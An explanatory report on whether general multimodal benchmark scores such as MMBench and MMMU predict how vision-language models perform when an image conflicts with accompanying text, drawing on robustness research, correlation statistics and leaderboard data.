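# Do General Multimodal Benchmark Scores Predict Performance When Image and Text Conflict?

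## General benchmarks and conflict tests

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. VLMs are used for tasks such as reading charts, describing photographs and extracting figures from scanned forms. Researchers compare them on general benchmarks, which are broad collections of questions about images, such as the well-known MMBench and MMMU. The text and image in these questions normally agree, and *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most multimodal evaluation assumes they do.

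A conflict test is designed so that some text, or the model's own expectation, points to a different answer from the image. Sharper perception and better reasoning should help with both general benchmarks and conflict tests, so models that score well on one may also score well on the other. But a model that relies on the accompanying text whenever it can loses no points for doing so while the text is true, so it could score well on general benchmarks and poorly on conflict tests.

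In a conflict test, a model might be given an image of a green star, the caption "A red star" and the question "What colour is the star?" If the rule of the test is that the image decides, "green" is correct, "red" follows the caption, and "blue" is wrong but doesn't match the caption. Conflict tests therefore need to report both conflict accuracy, the share of conflict items that the model gets right, and the following rate, the share on which it gives the wrong answer that the misleading cue suggests. The two need not add up to 100%, because the model can give other wrong answers, such as "blue". Both are hard to interpret without clean accuracy, the model's score on the same items without the caption, because a model that cannot tell green from red will fail with or without a false caption.

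Conflict tests can differ in which answer they count as correct. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) treats the image and the caption as equally valid sources. Its multiple-choice items offer the image's answer, the caption's answer, a distractor found in neither, and an option stating that the information conflicts. Only the last option counts as correct. In Pan and colleagues' test, the task instead determines in advance which source to trust. Scores from two conflict tests can therefore measure different behaviour even when the items look alike.

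### How a VLM reaches an answer

A VLM generally has two main parts, a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a further step projects those features into the space in which the language model represents words. The result is a string of visual tokens, a token being the small unit in which a language model handles its input. In the common design that Pan and colleagues describe, the model joins the visual tokens to the tokens of the caption and the question, and works on all of them as one sequence. It then writes its answer token by token:

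p(answer | image, caption, question) = p(y₁ | image, caption, question) × p(y₂ | image, caption, question, y₁) × …

Here y₁ is the first token of the answer, y₂ the second, and so on. Attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens in weighted amounts. In the star example, the model can draw on both the visual tokens that encode the colour green and the word "red" in the caption. The formula doesn't give the image precedence over the caption, so any precedence it has in practice comes from training.

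Pan and colleagues define a conflict as a difference between the model's most probable answer from the image alone and its most probable answer from the text alone. By this definition, a model that misreads a green star as red faces no conflict when the text also says red, even though the test's designer counts the item as a conflict. Measuring clean accuracy exposes such cases.

### How MMBench and MMMU work

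*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) is designed to measure many separate abilities. The 2024 revision has 3,217 multiple-choice questions covering 20 skills, with at least 125 questions for each. Some are perception skills, such as counting objects, recognising celebrities or judging whether two arrows point the same way, and others are reasoning skills, such as working out the social relation between people in a picture. Volunteers gathered the questions, more than 80% of them from the internet. The team reviewed by hand any question that more than half of a panel of language models could answer without the image, and removed those that were unsuitable. They also checked the questions that every VLM in a second panel got wrong, since these might contain errors.

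The scoring rule is stricter than ordinary multiple choice. Liu and colleagues ask the model each question as many times as there are options, shifting the options by one place each time, and give credit only if the model is right every time. In their example, the model must say how many apples are in an image, with the options 4, 3, 2 and 1. The correct answer, 4, starts as option A and then moves to D, C and B. The model picks it every time except when it is option C, so it gets no credit for the question.

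Rotating the answer options nearly eliminates the reward for guessing. A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time on one attempt, but right on all four attempts for only about 0.4% of questions. A model that always picks A scores zero. With rotation, OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-4V fell 10.8 points to 74.3%. Many models reply in sentences instead of letters, so a program first looks for an option letter, and if it finds none, GPT-4 matches the reply to an option. On a sample of these replies, GPT-4 agreed with human readers 91.5% of the time.

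*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests college-level knowledge with 11,550 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, from art and business to medicine and engineering. The images include diagrams, tables, sheet music and chemical structures. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice and the rest call for a short answer. Because models might already have been trained on the material, the team asked the students collecting questions to prefer those whose answers were not immediately available, such as those with answers at the back of the book. The team then discarded about 10% of the questions as too easy.

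The MMMU score is the share of all questions answered correctly. Software extracts the answer from the model's reply, and if a multiple-choice reply contains no valid answer, the software picks an option at random. Random guessing scores 22.1% on the 900 validation questions, the smaller set that developers use while tuning their models. A low score therefore means something different on MMMU than on MMBench. Yue and colleagues also had 90 final-year college students answer the validation questions in their own subjects, with textbooks but without internet searches. The lowest result was 76.2%, the middle one 82.6% and the highest 88.6%. GPT-4V scored 56.8% on the same questions.

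### Where the scores stand now

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement of February 2026 gives results for six models on both benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | MMMU | MMBench v1.1 (English, development set) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.2 | 93.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 85.0 | 93.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.3 | 94.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.7 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 80.6 | 89.7 |

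The best of these models answers more than 94% of MMBench questions correctly. Stanford AIMS's *MMBench V1.1 recorded answers*, an entry in a database of test results, marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that leading models score too near the top for it to separate them well. The MMBench column also comes from the development set, whose answers Liu and colleagues made public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. The two benchmarks rank these six models differently, with GPT-5.2 second on MMMU and last on MMBench.

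*MMMU-Pro* (2024) revised MMMU after finding that language models could answer some of the original questions without the image. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), dated September 1, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 90.64%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 89.88%. Vals AI compares these results with the student range and concludes that the leading models have slightly passed the best human experts. The comparison is rough because the students answered questions from the original MMMU. Scores also depend on the format. Vals AI used four options per question and measured Gemini 3 Pro at 87.51%, while Alibaba Cloud's announcement lists the same model at 81.0% under the same benchmark name.

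The top twelve models on the Vals AI list are within 2.6 points of one another, and the firm puts the standard deviation of a score at about one point. It has since stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. Developers are also turning to other tests. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published vision results with Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026 that include neither MMMU nor MMBench and mostly cover tasks such as operating a computer or a phone.

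Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, survey multimodal tests since 2012 and describe a recurring cycle in which researchers build a hard test, the next generation of models solves it, and those models turn out to have basic weaknesses despite their high scores. They attribute this partly to models exploiting statistical shortcuts and the format of a particular test. This is a reason to distrust any headline score, but it doesn't establish whether handling conflict between image and text is one of those weaknesses.

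### Three kinds of conflict

In the simplest kind of conflict, the image comes with false text, such as the caption "A red star", a retrieved document or a remark by the user. Popordanoska and colleagues make their items from everyday photographs with human-written captions. A language model changes exactly one detail in the caption, so that a snowboarder becomes a skier or an orange object becomes blue. They alter the caption rather than the photograph because edited pictures often look unnatural, which would add a second source of difficulty.

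Misleading text can also appear inside the image, as when someone writes "RED" across the green star. Researchers call this a typographic attack when the text is meant to change the model's answer. The word and the colour both reach the model through the vision encoder, so an instruction to trust the image no longer resolves the conflict. General benchmarks also reward reading text in images; text recognition is one of MMBench's 20 skills. To answer correctly about the star, a model must be able to read the word and still base its answer on the colour.

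Sometimes the image contradicts what the model expects, without any false text. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. A model asked how many dwarfs there are should answer six, but the fairy tale has seven. The model's language prior, which is the answer it favours from its training when it sees no image, is wrong here. HallusionBench, which also includes visual illusions, has items with this kind of conflict.

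In a conflict item, the evidence needed to answer is present but another cue contradicts it. Poor image quality is a different problem, because blur or noise removes information without suggesting a rival answer. A badly blurred star may leave a model unable to tell the colour, but nothing pushes it towards "red" in particular. An experiment that blurs an image and adds a false caption therefore needs a separate measurement with blur alone, to show how much of the drop in performance the caption caused. Questions with missing information also differ from conflict, since a good model should decline to answer if the star is outside the frame.

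Hallucination tests are closer to conflict tests than general benchmarks are. A VLM hallucinates an object when it reports one that the image does not contain. The standard test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), consists of yes-or-no questions such as whether there is an elephant in the image. According to Ren and colleagues, its images come from three public collections and its main measures are accuracy, precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right), recall (the share of the objects present that it confirms) and F1, which combines precision and recall. A question about an absent elephant mentions an elephant without asserting that there is one. Expectation may still influence the answer, for instance if the image shows a savannah. But a wrong "yes" could equally come from misperceiving the image or from a tendency to agree, and a yes-or-no answer is not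 enough to distinguish these causes. A conflict item supplies a known wrong answer, so testers can check whether the model gives it.

### Why the question matters

Contradictions between text and images occur in ordinary work. Popordanoska and colleagues give the examples of a medical system that reports no abnormalities when the X-ray shows a fracture, and a financial document whose text and scanned amounts differ. A report may also belong to the wrong patient. Pan and colleagues add outdated descriptions, document retrieval errors, and navigation instructions that contradict a car's camera images of the road.

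People who choose a model for such work usually see general scores first. Developers publish them in launch announcements, and Vals AI lists accuracy next to price and response time. There, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 89.08%, less than two points below Claude Fable 5.1, at under a tenth of the price. The cheaper model looks like an easy choice for a company that processes scanned invoices, provided that the two models are also about equally good at noticing when a typed total differs from the scanned one.

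## What it means for one score to predict another

To find out whether general benchmarks predict conflict tests, researchers score the same models on both and compare the results. They often summarise the comparison with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which depends only on the order of the models. It is 1 if the two tests rank the models identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that one ranking is little help in guessing the other. For n models without ties,

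ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

Here are five invented models, with all figures in per cent except the drop, which is in percentage points:

| Model | General score | Clean accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Conflict drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | 65 | 30 | 68 |
| B | 86 | 90 | 54 | 36 | 60 |
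| C | 81 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 75 |
| D | 77 | 70 | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 38 | 22 | 63 |

The general score ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, and conflict accuracy ranks them A, C, B, D, E. Only B and C change places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Someone who only wants the most correct answers on conflict items could choose a model by its general score and do well.

The other two measures describe how much the conflict hurts each model. The conflict drop is clean accuracy minus conflict accuracy, and retention is conflict accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Ranked from smallest drop to largest, the models are C, D, E, A, B, which gives Σd² = 30 and ρ = −0.5. Models with higher general scores therefore tend to lose more accuracy. Ranked from highest retention to lowest, they are C, D, A, E, B, which gives Σd² = 22 and ρ = −0.1. The general score is thus a good predictor of conflict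 accuracy but not of how much the conflict hurts a model.

### Why drop and retention depend on clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is linked to the drop partly because the drop is clean accuracy minus conflict accuracy. If two models each lose a quarter of their correct answers, the one that starts higher has the larger drop. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 60% drops 20 points, while one that falls from 40% to 30% drops 10. The link would appear even if clean and conflict accuracy were uncorrelated. In that case, if both varied equally across models, clean accuracy would have a correlation of 0.71 with the drop.

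Retention corrects for the starting level, but guessing distorts it. A model that ignores both image and caption and guesses among four options scores about 25% with or without the conflict. Its retention is therefore about 100% and its drop about zero, both better than those of all five models in the table. Luck in the clean test also affects both measures. If model C by luck scores 84% on the clean test instead of 80%, its drop grows from 20 points to 24 and its retention falls from 75% to 71%, even though it handles conflict no differently.

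### The fitted line in image classification

Researchers working on image classifiers, which assign photographs to categories, met this problem several years earlier. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on test sets that differ from it, a difference called a distribution shift. They give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new photographs, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

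Their answer was to compare each model with what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. They plotted accuracy on the shifted test against accuracy on the standard test for 78 ordinary models and fitted a line. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that line:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

where β gives the height of the line. A straight line through the five invented models predicts a conflict accuracy of 54% for model C, which scores 60%, and 60% for model B, which scores 54%. So C is six points better than expected and B six points worse. Model A has the second-largest drop in the table, yet it is slightly above the line. Five models are far too few for a trustworthy line, and Taori and colleagues also rescaled the axes so that a gain near 0% or 100% counts for more than the same gain in the middle.

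The line fitted real classifiers very well. On ImageNetV2, which carefully repeats the original ImageNet test with new photographs, standard accuracy accounted for practically all the variation in accuracy on the new test (r² = 1.00). Every model did worse on the new photographs, but by a predictable amount. Most methods meant to make classifiers robust left them on the line. The main exception was training on much more data, but it helped only some models, by about two points at most on ImageNetV2.

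Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, because a model can rise above the line while becoming less accurate. Relative robustness is the change in a model's accuracy on the shifted test when researchers apply a method to it. On a test made of neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained to withstand deliberate pixel-level attacks were on average 6.7 points above the line, but their accuracy on that test was 8.5 points lower than without that training. A VLM trained to resist false captions could show the same pattern if it also became worse at ordinary questions.

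In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 trained models and named the pattern. Between CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and a newly collected version of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line. If conflict tests behaved like this, a model's general score would be nearly enough to predict its score on them.

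But the linear pattern did not hold in some of their tests. In one, models had to recognise tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on hospitals in the training data scored from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images also weakened the pattern.

### When the line fails

Later work found that better standard accuracy sometimes goes with worse accuracy after a shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in several real datasets. They point out that researchers who keep only the models with the best standard accuracy will miss it, because they have discarded the models that do best after the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that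 wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation negative.

The explanation most relevant to conflict tests concerns shortcuts, which are cues that usually go with the right answer without being the reason for it, such as a grassy background in pictures of cows. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically what kind of shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and showed that the line disappears under such a shift. They also checked the leading test sets and found that most still show the line, which suggests that the shortcuts in those tests never point to the wrong answer. In a conflict test they do, and the shortcut is often the accompanying text. The neat lines between photograph collections are therefore weak evidence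 that MMBench will predict conflict accuracy.

An overall correlation can also hide an opposite trend among some of the items. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to judge whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal and tested them on X-rays from a different source. Standard accuracy and accuracy on all the new X-rays had a correlation of 0.86. The team then used an algorithm to find the subset with the lowest correlation. In that subset, which had 55,000 images (77% of the total), the correlation was −0.60. Because such a search could pick up chance patterns, they chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. In a collection of drawings and photographs, by contrast, the largest subset with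 a clear negative trend held only 6% of the images. Conflict tests should therefore report each type of conflict separately, since a pooled score could combine captions that fool strong models less often than weak ones with captions that fool them more often.

Taori and colleagues compared how far models were above the line on ImageNetV2 with how well they handled artificially altered images. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and simulated fog, and −0.05 for deliberate pixel-level attacks. Many conflict tests are also artificial, because researchers write the false captions themselves. Success on them may therefore not carry over to the errors in real documents.

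### What distorts a correlation

Chance error in either test pulls a correlation towards zero. Psychologists describe the error by a test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between those who take it. The effect follows a simple formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Here r is Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of ranks; ρ weakens in much the same way. On a conflict test of 100 items where models score around 60%, luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. If the real differences between models have a standard deviation of 6 points, the test's reliability is 36/(36 + 24), or 0.6. If the general benchmark's reliability is 0.9 and the true correlation is 0.8, the observed correlation would be only about 0.59.

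A narrow range of models has a similar effect. If the correlation is 0.8 across models of all strengths, it falls to about 0.41 among models whose general scores vary only a third as much, even though the underlying relation is the same. This applies to the leading VLMs, whose MMMU-Pro scores are very close together. Conversely, a sample that runs from tiny old models to the newest large ones will give a high correlation between almost any two tests, but that correlation doesn't help someone choose among the newest models.

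The choice of models can even change the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared scores on two text benchmarks, MATH, which consists of mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. The correlation was about +0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, explaining that larger models do better on both tests, which hides the smaller group's trade-off when all the models are pooled.

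Including related models makes a correlation look more certain than it is. Developers release several sizes and versions of one model, and others adapt it further, so twenty entries in a table may provide far fewer than twenty independent data points. Sha and Zhao count about 700 families of related models among more than 8,400 model evaluations.

The uncertainty is large even with independent models. Suppose 20 of them give a ρ of 0.67. A common way to find the margin of error, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts the correlation to a scale on which chance errors are roughly symmetric:

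z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

This gives a z of 0.81, with a standard error of about 0.27 for ranks. The 95% interval is 0.81 ± 0.53, which converts back to a ρ between about 0.3 and 0.9, so the general score might be an excellent guide or a poor one. If the 20 models are ten pairs of near-copies, the interval for ρ widens to about 0 to 0.9.

When the top models all score near a benchmark's maximum, chance can change their order. Suppose the general benchmark becomes so easy that models A, B and C all score about 95%, and they rank C, B, A by chance. Then ρ with conflict accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7, even though the models haven't changed.

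Test designers can also distort a correlation by keeping only the items that a particular model got wrong. If they filtered the conflict test this way using model B, B would necessarily score zero and drop from third place to last, and ρ would fall from 0.9 to 0.4. Taori and colleagues saw this effect in ImageNet-A, a test built from photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to the chance level of 0.5%. Among stronger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. The plot therefore bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy, and a single correlation coefficient cannot describe that bend. Tests built this way can also become outdated quickly. On Swag, a language test filtered against existing models, the best model scored 59% at publication, and two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

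### Agreement between tests and construct validity

Even a precise, undistorted correlation between two tests doesn't show what they measure. Psychologists call the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure its construct validity. The classic method for checking it comes from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). The method requires that different ways of measuring the same trait agree (convergent validity) and that a test not agree too closely with tests of something else (discriminant validity).

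Both require at least two traits and two methods, because every score mixes the trait with the method used to measure it. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of one another for courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74. But their ratings for courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of the agreement between the courtesy and honesty ratings came from the method, perhaps because children who liked a classmate rated that classmate highly on everything.

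MMBench and many conflict tests share a method, multiple-choice questions, so a model that is good at eliminating options or replying in the required format may do well on both kinds of test. To separate these skills from the handling of conflict, researchers could run a general test and a conflict test, each in multiple-choice and free-answer versions, and compare all the correlations. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, scores on the two versions of the conflict test should clearly correlate, and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with general test scores, even when the general and conflict tests share a format. The abilities should also be related in the same way whichever format is used.

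Campbell and Fiske also describe a supposed ability that failed this check. A 1930s test of social intelligence had parts for memory, comprehension and vocabulary, as did a test of ordinary mental alertness. The three social parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated with the matching part of the ordinary test at 0.31 to 0.48. The results gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

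A high correlation between a general benchmark and a conflict test may mean that buyers can rely on the general score. But if the conflict test correlates as closely with a general benchmark such as MMBench as it does with other conflict tests, it may not be measuring anything new. A low correlation may mean that the conflict test measures a different ability, or only that its scores are mostly noise, since noisy scores correlate weakly with everything. The result stays ambiguous until the conflict tests are shown to correlate with one another.

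### One general ability or several

How well one benchmark can predict another also depends on whether a single ability lies behind most scores. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general intelligence to explain this. AI models show the same tendency across benchmarks, often more strongly.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a model of benchmark scores on this idea. It gives every AI model a single capability number, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D:

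score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the score is 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an invented benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, the formula gives GPT-4o 39% and GPT-5 79%. A higher C always gives a higher score, so under this formula all benchmarks rank models in the same order, apart from noise. If the formula held exactly, only noise in the two tests would limit how well MMBench predicts conflict accuracy.

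Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. That is impressive for one number per model, though they grant that no single number can capture what a model can do. One exception is GeoBench, a multimodal test on which Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse. They regard this as weak evidence that the companies have focused on different skills.

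Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that size affects language models so strongly that a common factor extracted from their scores may simply stand in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Scores on two tests would then correlate because larger models do better on both, even if the tests require different skills. Kearns instead proposes the structured capabilities model, in which size influences several capabilities and these produce the scores, with some measurement error. It removes the dominant factor, and it predicts scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than methods that extrapolate from size. All of these data are text-only. Comparing VLMs of similar size would help show whether the general score still predicts performance when image and text conflict.

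The common factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined 39 language models. On four text benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024. The later figure comes from just four models, all of them strong, and a narrow range of scores lowers correlations whether or not abilities have become more separate.

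Even when one factor dominates a set of benchmark scores, it can predict a particular skill poorly. Sha and Zhao found that the scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six text benchmarks, behave like roughly two independent measurements. The model with the highest average ranked only 441st of 4,576 in mathematics.

The most direct evidence on images comes from Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They confirmed a general factor across ten benchmarks and 156 models, then gave ten multimodal models three psychological tests in text and image versions. In one test, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and is given a record of its earlier moves. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on this test when it saw only a picture of the boxes, and 0.99 when it also had a text description of the same situation. The models did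 worse with images on all three tests, but images made no significant difference to the 11 people who tried the box search.

A gap of this kind doesn't prove that vision is a separate ability, because every model could do worse on images while the ranking stayed the same. Haznitrama and colleagues found that their tests correlate positively with standard benchmarks, though they argue that the tests also measure something those benchmarks miss. But the text and the picture always agreed in their experiments.

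## Do model rankings agree? Evidence from leaderboards

Public leaderboards list scores for the same models on many benchmarks, so we can use them to check whether models with high general scores also handle conflicts between image and text well. One large collection comes from *VLMEvalKit* (2024), an open-source toolkit for evaluating vision-language models. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used its results for more than 100 models to measure how much benchmarks duplicate one another.

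They assume that tests of similar abilities should rank models similarly. For each skill in a benchmark, they calculate the rank correlation with every other skill and take the average:

redundancy of skill i = (sum of ρ between skill i and each other skill) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of skills. A high value means that a separate score for that skill adds little information.

Zhang and colleagues measured the correlations between skills on MMBench separately for the 50 models with the best overall scores and the 50 with the worst. In the bottom group, most pairs of skills had correlations above 0.6. In the top group, the correlations were noticeably lower and varied more from skill to skill. For example, scores for judging the emotion in an image correlated closely with scores for judging social relations, while scores for recognising celebrities were largely independent of those for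 other skills.

Their explanation is that weak models lack basic abilities, and gaining these improves every skill at once, while strong models already have the basics and differ in more specialised ways. If the top 50 are also closer together in ability, that alone would lower the correlations. Either way, the overall score predicts any one skill less well among the models most people would consider using. MMBench contains almost no conflict between text and image, so the skills it tests correlate less among strong models even without that conflict. Resistance to false text may also correlate less with those skills.

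The study also helps rule out the explanation that benchmarks disagree because they have too few questions. Across 18 benchmarks, including MMBench, MMMU and HallusionBench, a random half of the questions was on average enough to reproduce the full ranking with a correlation of 0.95. That figure overstates the tests' reliability because the half is part of the whole. If two separate halves have a correlation of r, each half has a correlation of √((1 + r)/2) with the whole, so 0.95 implies an r of about 0.8 and a reliability of about 0.9 for the full test. This is still high, although ranking the top 50 models as stably as the bottom 50 required more questions.

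Zhang and colleagues compared separate benchmarks only in mathematics, using 37 models and four tests, so they did not examine conflict between image and text. The four rankings agreed less than one might expect for tests of the same subject. MathVista's ranking agreed least with the others, and 30–40% of its questions were about something other than traditional mathematics, such as everyday photographs. When the team removed these questions, MathVista's agreement with the other three rose significantly. A conflict test could likewise disagree with MMBench for a reason unrelated to conflict, for instance because many of its items require reading small print.

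### MMBench, MMMU and HallusionBench

The leaderboard test closest to a conflict test is *HallusionBench* (2023), which has 1,129 questions on 346 figures, many of them illusions or pictures that contradict what a model learned in training. Results from *PairBench* (2025), which tests how reliably VLMs compare visual inputs, narrow the range of possible correlations between HallusionBench and general benchmarks. PairBench's main score, MMScore, had rank correlations of 0.89 with MMMU, 0.81 with MMBench and 0.75 with HallusionBench across the same 23 models from the Open VLM Leaderboard.

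Two rankings that both resemble a third cannot be completely unlike each other. If their correlations with the third are a and b, the correlation r between them must satisfy

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ r ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For MMMU and HallusionBench, a is 0.89 and b is 0.75. The product is 0.67 and the square root is 0.30, so r lies between 0.37 and 0.97. The table gives these limits for both general benchmarks. The limits are this report's own calculations from the published correlations, and *PairBench* does not report them.

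| Pair of benchmarks | Lowest possible ρ | Middle of the range | Highest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU and HallusionBench | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MMBench and HallusionBench | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

The correlation would equal the middle value if the two benchmarks shared nothing beyond what MMScore captures. For these 23 models, the general rankings and the HallusionBench ranking agree to some extent, but the limits allow anything from a weak relation to a nearly perfect one. The sample also includes several sizes and versions of the same models, so the 23 are not independent. Even if they were, the correlation of 0.75 would have a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.9.

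*ChEF* (2023), a framework for testing early VLMs, also reports that hallucination performance correlated strongly with MMBench accuracy. However, it found that some models favoured particular answer letters. LLaVA and LAMM preferred option D to option C, while Shikra preferred A to D. This bias could affect many multiple-choice tests, and when two tests share it, their results can agree for reasons unrelated to vision.

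Even a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 with MMMU would not mean that MMMU measures something specific to conflict. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs could extract information from images, such as the items on a menu, and put it into a prescribed data format. The share of fields that models filled in correctly had a correlation of 0.79 with their MMMU scores, and the same correlation with their scores on BFCL, a test of using software tools that involves no images. Correlations of this size may reflect the general factor behind most benchmark scores.

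HallusionBench scores from different sources are not always comparable either. *DreamRealm* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce hallucination, evaluates models on only the 951 HallusionBench questions that come with an image. The other 178 have no image, so a score that includes them partly reflects general knowledge, which MMMU also tests.

### Deceptive questions about videos

*TraceAV-Bench* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison by testing the same models on both ordinary and deceptive questions. The benchmark is for models that process video with sound and has 2,200 multiple-choice questions about 578 long videos. The ordinary questions cover 12 tasks, such as putting events in order, counting and matching a sound to its source. Each requires evidence from several moments in the video.

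Each of the 625 deceptive questions contains a false premise that the model must reject. Some describe something visible in the video and then ask about a sound that never occurs. For a video of goals and celebrations, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly accepted that the crowd was chanting, although the soundtrack had only general cheering. Others start from a real sound and ask about something that never appears. A third group joins real but unrelated moments into a false story. These questions resemble conflict items because the wording suggests an answer that the recording contradicts.

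Feng and colleagues conclude that general performance does not reliably indicate robustness to hallucination. As part of their evidence, they took each of 14 models separately and correlated its accuracy on the ordinary questions about a video with its accuracy on the deceptive questions about the same video. The correlations ranged from −0.121 to 0.126, with a mean of −0.005. So a model that does well on the ordinary questions about one video is no more likely than usual to reject a false premise about that video. These correlations do not compare models with each other.

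Model rankings could still agree perfectly despite the near-zero correlations across videos. If one model answered 80% of both ordinary and deceptive questions correctly and another answered 40% of both, with errors scattered at random over the videos, the correlation would be zero for each model, but the first would be better on both kinds of question. The near-zero correlations are also partly due to the small number of questions per video. Each video has on average fewer than three ordinary questions and about one deceptive question, so a model's deceptive score on a single video is usually either 0% or 100%.

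To compare rankings, one needs each model's overall scores. Feng and colleagues give these for 15 models, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions | Rank, ordinary | Rank, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 84.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 76.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.3 | 79.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 64.9 | 4 | 9 |
| Ming-Flash-Omni-2.0 | 51.7 | 67.1 | 5 | 6 |
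| Gemini 2 Flash | 51.6 | 77.9 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 48.4 | 67.5 | 7 | 5 |
| OmniVinci-9B | 47.4 | 42.8 | 8 | 11 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 44.8 | 66.5 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.1 | 56.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 40.9 | 66.6 | 11 | 7 |
| Video-SALMONN 2 | 38.6 | 41.0 | 12 | 12 |
| HumanOmni-7B | 38.5 | 33.4 | 13 | 13 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-AV-7B | 30.4 | 28.3 | 14 | 15 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 26.9 | 30.7 | 15 | 14 |

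The squared rank differences add up to 72, so ρ = 1 − 432/3,360 = 0.87, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 0.96. Feng and colleagues do not report this correlation or the others calculated here from the table. Across the whole range of models, the ordinary score predicts the deceptive one well.

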